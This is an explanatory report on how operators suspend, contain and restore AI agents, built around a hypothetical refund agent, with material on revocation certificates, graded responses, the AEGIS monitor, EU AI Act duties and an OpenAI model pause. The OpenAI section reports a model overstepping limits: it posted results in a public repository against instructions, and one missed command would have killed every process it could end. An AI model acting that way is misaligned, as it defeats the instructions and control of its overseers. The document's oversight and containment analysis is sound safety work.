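Queued work needs its own check, since a refund approved at 10:29 may still be waiting when the suspension comes at 10:30. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, give every approved action a signed certificate containing the current "revocation epoch", which is a number. When an operator suspends something, the software raises the number, say from 7 to 8. A separate program called the broker carries out all actions, and it refuses any certificate with an old number. He and Yu state two rules, in which *d* is a class of actions such as refunds, *C* is a proposed action and Ω is a certificate:

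Suspended(*d*) ⇒ Admit(*C*) = False, for every *C* in *d*

Revoked(Ω) ⇒ Execute(Ω) = False

The rule for *d* blocks new refunds no matter which agent requests them, so the refund agent can't get around it by passing a request to a sub-agent. It also stops any healthy agents that pay refunds. The rule for Ω cancels refunds that the software has approved but not yet paid.

In a prototype, the new number reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The prototype ran on one workstation, so sending the number between data centres would probably take longer. If a network failure keeps a broker from getting the current number, the broker refuses high-consequence actions. But He and Yu don't say that it refuses minor ones, so a shop that classed $60 refunds as minor might keep paying them during the failure.

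A suspension cannot undo a completed payment. The system by He and Yu marks such actions in its records so that people can try to repair the damage. After the faulty update, the shop would have about 12 wrongful refunds to recover or write off.

A suspension can also stop more than the operator intended if the controls aren't precise enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. Similarly, if the shop can't switch off gift refunds separately, a fault in them will force it to stop every refund.

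Operators should test all of this before they need it. Oswal and Cadeddu found that one of their own components, meant to verify records, had verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter. The shop could suspend its agent at a quiet hour and check that a queued test refund fails.

### Graded responses

The shop can often limit the damage without suspending the agent. The table shows what several responses would achieve after the faulty update, when the agent pays 20 wrongful refunds an hour.

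| Response | What changes | Wrongful refunds an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Staff receive a message | 20 |
| Slow down | The agent works at half speed | 10 |
| Require approval | An employee checks each flagged refund | 4 |
| Remove a tool | The agent answers questions but cannot pay | 0 |
| Suspend | The agent stops and the software keeps its state | 0 |
| Terminate | The software ends the session and revokes credentials | 0 |

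Removing the payment tool prevents wrongful refunds as completely as suspension does, and customers can still ask where their parcels are. Suspension is safer if staff don't yet know which of the agent's tools the fault affects.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, recommends that triggers which are often wrong should lead only to responses that cause little disruption. At the shop, one flag could justify holding one refund for an employee to review, while 12 flags in 200 actions could justify removing the payment tool. Under the framework, dangers such as a collision trigger an immediate response regardless of the other measurements. Eide and Holt have not tested the framework and have no operating data for setting thresholds.

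In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a system they built for the computing clusters that scientists share. AEGIS records which files an agent opens, where it connects and which programs it starts, and checks these against what the agent's task permits. As with GAAT's levels, the response depends on severity. A minor violation slows the agent's job, a moderate one removes its access to shared files, a severe one suspends the job, and a critical one terminates it and revokes the agent's credentials.

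The researchers ran four kinds of data-stealing attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them. The median detection delay was about half a second, because AEGIS checked once a second and each attack began midway between checks. With a check every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds.

Between 50 and 519 bytes left the cluster before detection, depending on the attack. In a separate controlled version of the same four attacks, the total sent ranged from 50 to 521 bytes, so nearly all the data had probably gone before any response could begin. The paper gives no figures for how long AEGIS took to slow, suspend or terminate a job, so its results show that detection was fast but don't show how quickly AEGIS could contain an attack.

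AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions. With a sample this small, the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would mean 14 false alerts an hour at the shop.

### Work cut off halfway

Suppose the suspension takes effect after the payment company refunds $60 for the cracked kettle but before the agent records the refund. The shop's records show that the customer is still owed money, so the employee who takes over pays her again. If the agent records refunds before paying them, a suspension between the two steps leaves the customer unpaid, although the records show that she received the money.

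Eide and Holt distinguish withdrawing a system's authority from stopping it. In their example, a robot is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, and an abrupt stop could hurt the patient. They propose these steps:

1. The robot switches to a restricted mode and slows down.
2. It finishes the movement as far as a safe position, such as one where the patient has support.
3. It asks a qualified person to take over.
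4. If nobody does so in time, it makes a controlled stop.

An immediate power cut remains available for emergencies.

The shop can apply the same idea by blocking new payments while letting the agent record those already made. It can also give each refund a unique reference and have the payment company reject any refund whose reference was already used for a payment, so an employee who retries the kettle refund doesn't pay the customer twice.

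Other software may depend on the agent too, and AWS recommends preparing a fallback that this software can switch to. A fallback or a person must take over immediately when waiting could hurt someone. A refund can usually wait an hour, but if the agent also forwards reports of kettles that give electric shocks, a suspension would leave those reports unread while customers kept using the kettles. The shop could have a simple program send every message that mentions shocks, burns or fire to an employee on call, and it should set this up before it allows automatic suspensions.

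Staff can take over only if there are enough of them. If the agent handles 200 actions an hour and one employee handles 20, replacing the agent takes ten people. With only four, the backlog grows by 120 actions an hour. Eide and Holt propose that the operator decide in advance who is qualified to take over, how quickly they must respond, and what happens if nobody is available.

The same preparations also help when the control system fails. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, an outage of the authorisation service stops every agent at once, which they consider the right choice for a security control.

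### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a whole model from internal use and later brought it back. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed a benchmark's conflicting instructions and posted them in a public code repository. Although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

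OpenAI then paused access to the model. People made that decision, and the post mentions no number or rate of violations that triggered it. During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session without waiting for a person. The user then reviews the session and may let the model continue if the monitor was wrong.

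To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that it rated all the missed ones low severity. It doesn't give percentages or the number of cases. A replay may also fail to reproduce the original behaviour, because the model does not always make the same choices. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. OpenAI seems to have rated this command by its actual effect rather than the harm it could have caused.

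OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the post does not give the number of sessions, how often the monitor paused one by mistake, or how often users continued after a correct warning. The last figure would be especially useful, because a user waiting for a result has a reason to dismiss the warning.

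### Conditions for return

Before the refund agent returns, staff should read the log and find out why the flag rate rose. If an update made the agent misread the returns policy, they need to repair the agent. If the judge misread the word "recalled", they should repair the judge and restore the agent at once. If a courier crushed hundreds of boxes, the agent and the judge may both be working correctly, and the shop needs to measure a new healthy flag rate. Eide and Holt make a similar distinction for robots. When the surroundings have changed too much for the old baseline to give a fair comparison, they call for a new certification instead of reducing the robot's authority.

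Eide and Holt propose a gradual return for a system that has lost some or all of its authority. The system starts in shadow mode, where it still proposes actions but a person must confirm each consequential one before it happens. It then goes through a supervised trial with a fixed length and set of tasks. Before it regains its authority, an audit must confirm the cause and the repair. If the operator had revoked its authorisation, the system must also pass the full certification again.

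The shadow period has to be long enough to reveal a partial repair. The ten or so trial calls that a software circuit breaker allows are too few. In one hour, or 200 actions, a healthy refund agent proposes about one violation and an unrepaired one about 20, so staff would easily notice a repair that had failed completely. But if the repair only reduced the violation rate to 2%, the agent would propose about four violations, and a shop that accepted up to four would pass that agent 63% of the time. If the shop ran the test for five hours, or 1,000 actions, and accepted up to ten violations, a healthy agent would pass about 99% of the time and the partly repaired one about 1%.

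Eide and Holt also require the new certification to cover the original failure. The shop should therefore test whether the agent still issues late refunds without an employee's approval, even if it performs well on a fresh sample of ordinary requests.

The shop must also empty the rolling window, or the 12 old flags could suspend the agent again at its first action. Emptying the window should not delete anything from the log. Eide and Holt keep the raw records unchanged and reset only the limits derived from them. They argue that without any reset, occasional measurement errors would gradually reduce a long-running system's authority to nothing. The shop should also keep a record of past suspensions, since three in a month would be a sign that its repairs are not working.

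Eide and Holt also argue for a clear route back because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. At the shop, a team afraid of losing its agent might log fewer events or mark doubtful refunds as undecidable. The argument is plausible, but they offer no evidence that operators behave this way. Making return too easy would also be a problem, because a team that could restart the agent in five minutes would have little reason to look for the cause.

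### Overrides and tired reviewers

Restarting the agent should require more authority than stopping it. A mistaken suspension costs the shop about $600 an hour in extra staff work, while restarting the agent while it still has the severe fault costs about $1,200 an hour in wrongful refunds. The difference would be much greater if the violations could injure someone. Eide and Holt let software reduce a system's authority automatically but require a person to approve any expansion. AWS recommends that several people authorise a restoration. The shop could let any employee stop the agent but require two to restart it, including one who did not work on the repair.

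He and Yu warn against emergency overrides that bypass the control system, because these leave no reliable record of who approved what and on which evidence. They would put emergency actions through the same system, with narrow permissions that expire quickly and a required review afterwards. For example, if staff could not keep up with returns on the Saturday before Christmas, a manager might restore the agent for two hours and only for refunds under $20.

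Reviewers who approve many actions may stop reading them carefully. He and Yu assume this happens but do not measure it. They propose showing reviewers a standard summary of the action and its evidence instead of the agent's raw reasoning. Their prototype sent people 68.2% fewer actions than a process in which people approve everything, but they did not test whether the reviewers then made better decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers who had answered many prompts refused the dangerous command less often, which is some evidence of fatigue.

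Fatigue matters most at the shop during shadow running, when staff must confirm 1,000 actions in five hours. If they missed half of the violations, the partly repaired agent would appear to commit about 10 instead of 20 and would pass the trial 58% of the time instead of 1%. The shop can divide the work among several employees and mix in refunds it knows are wrong to see how many they catch.

### Duties under EU law

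The EU's AI Act includes duties to log, to make stopping possible and to suspend. They apply to "high-risk" AI systems:

- **Logging.** Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Deployers, the organisations that use them, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the unofficial guide agentliability-eu.pages.dev.
- **Human ability to stop.** Article 14 requires that people can interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", in words Perez quotes, and that it halts in a safe state.
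- **Suspension.** Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and, if it presents a risk, to inform those concerned and suspend its use, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

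An ordinary refund agent does not appear to be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants for the shop would be. Since 2 August 2026, the shop has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

The legal duty to suspend depends on a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, not on a violation rate. If a recruitment agent began rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, the deployer could not wait for 12 flags in 200 actions before suspending it. A dozen wrongful refunds, however, would probably not create such a risk.

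Having a way to stop a system does not ensure that anyone uses it. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them, although language models, not people, classified the incidents. In incidents involving agents where a stop had been possible, the missing piece was usually the technical means to carry it out.

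Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. Operators therefore have to write most of the conditions for return themselves.
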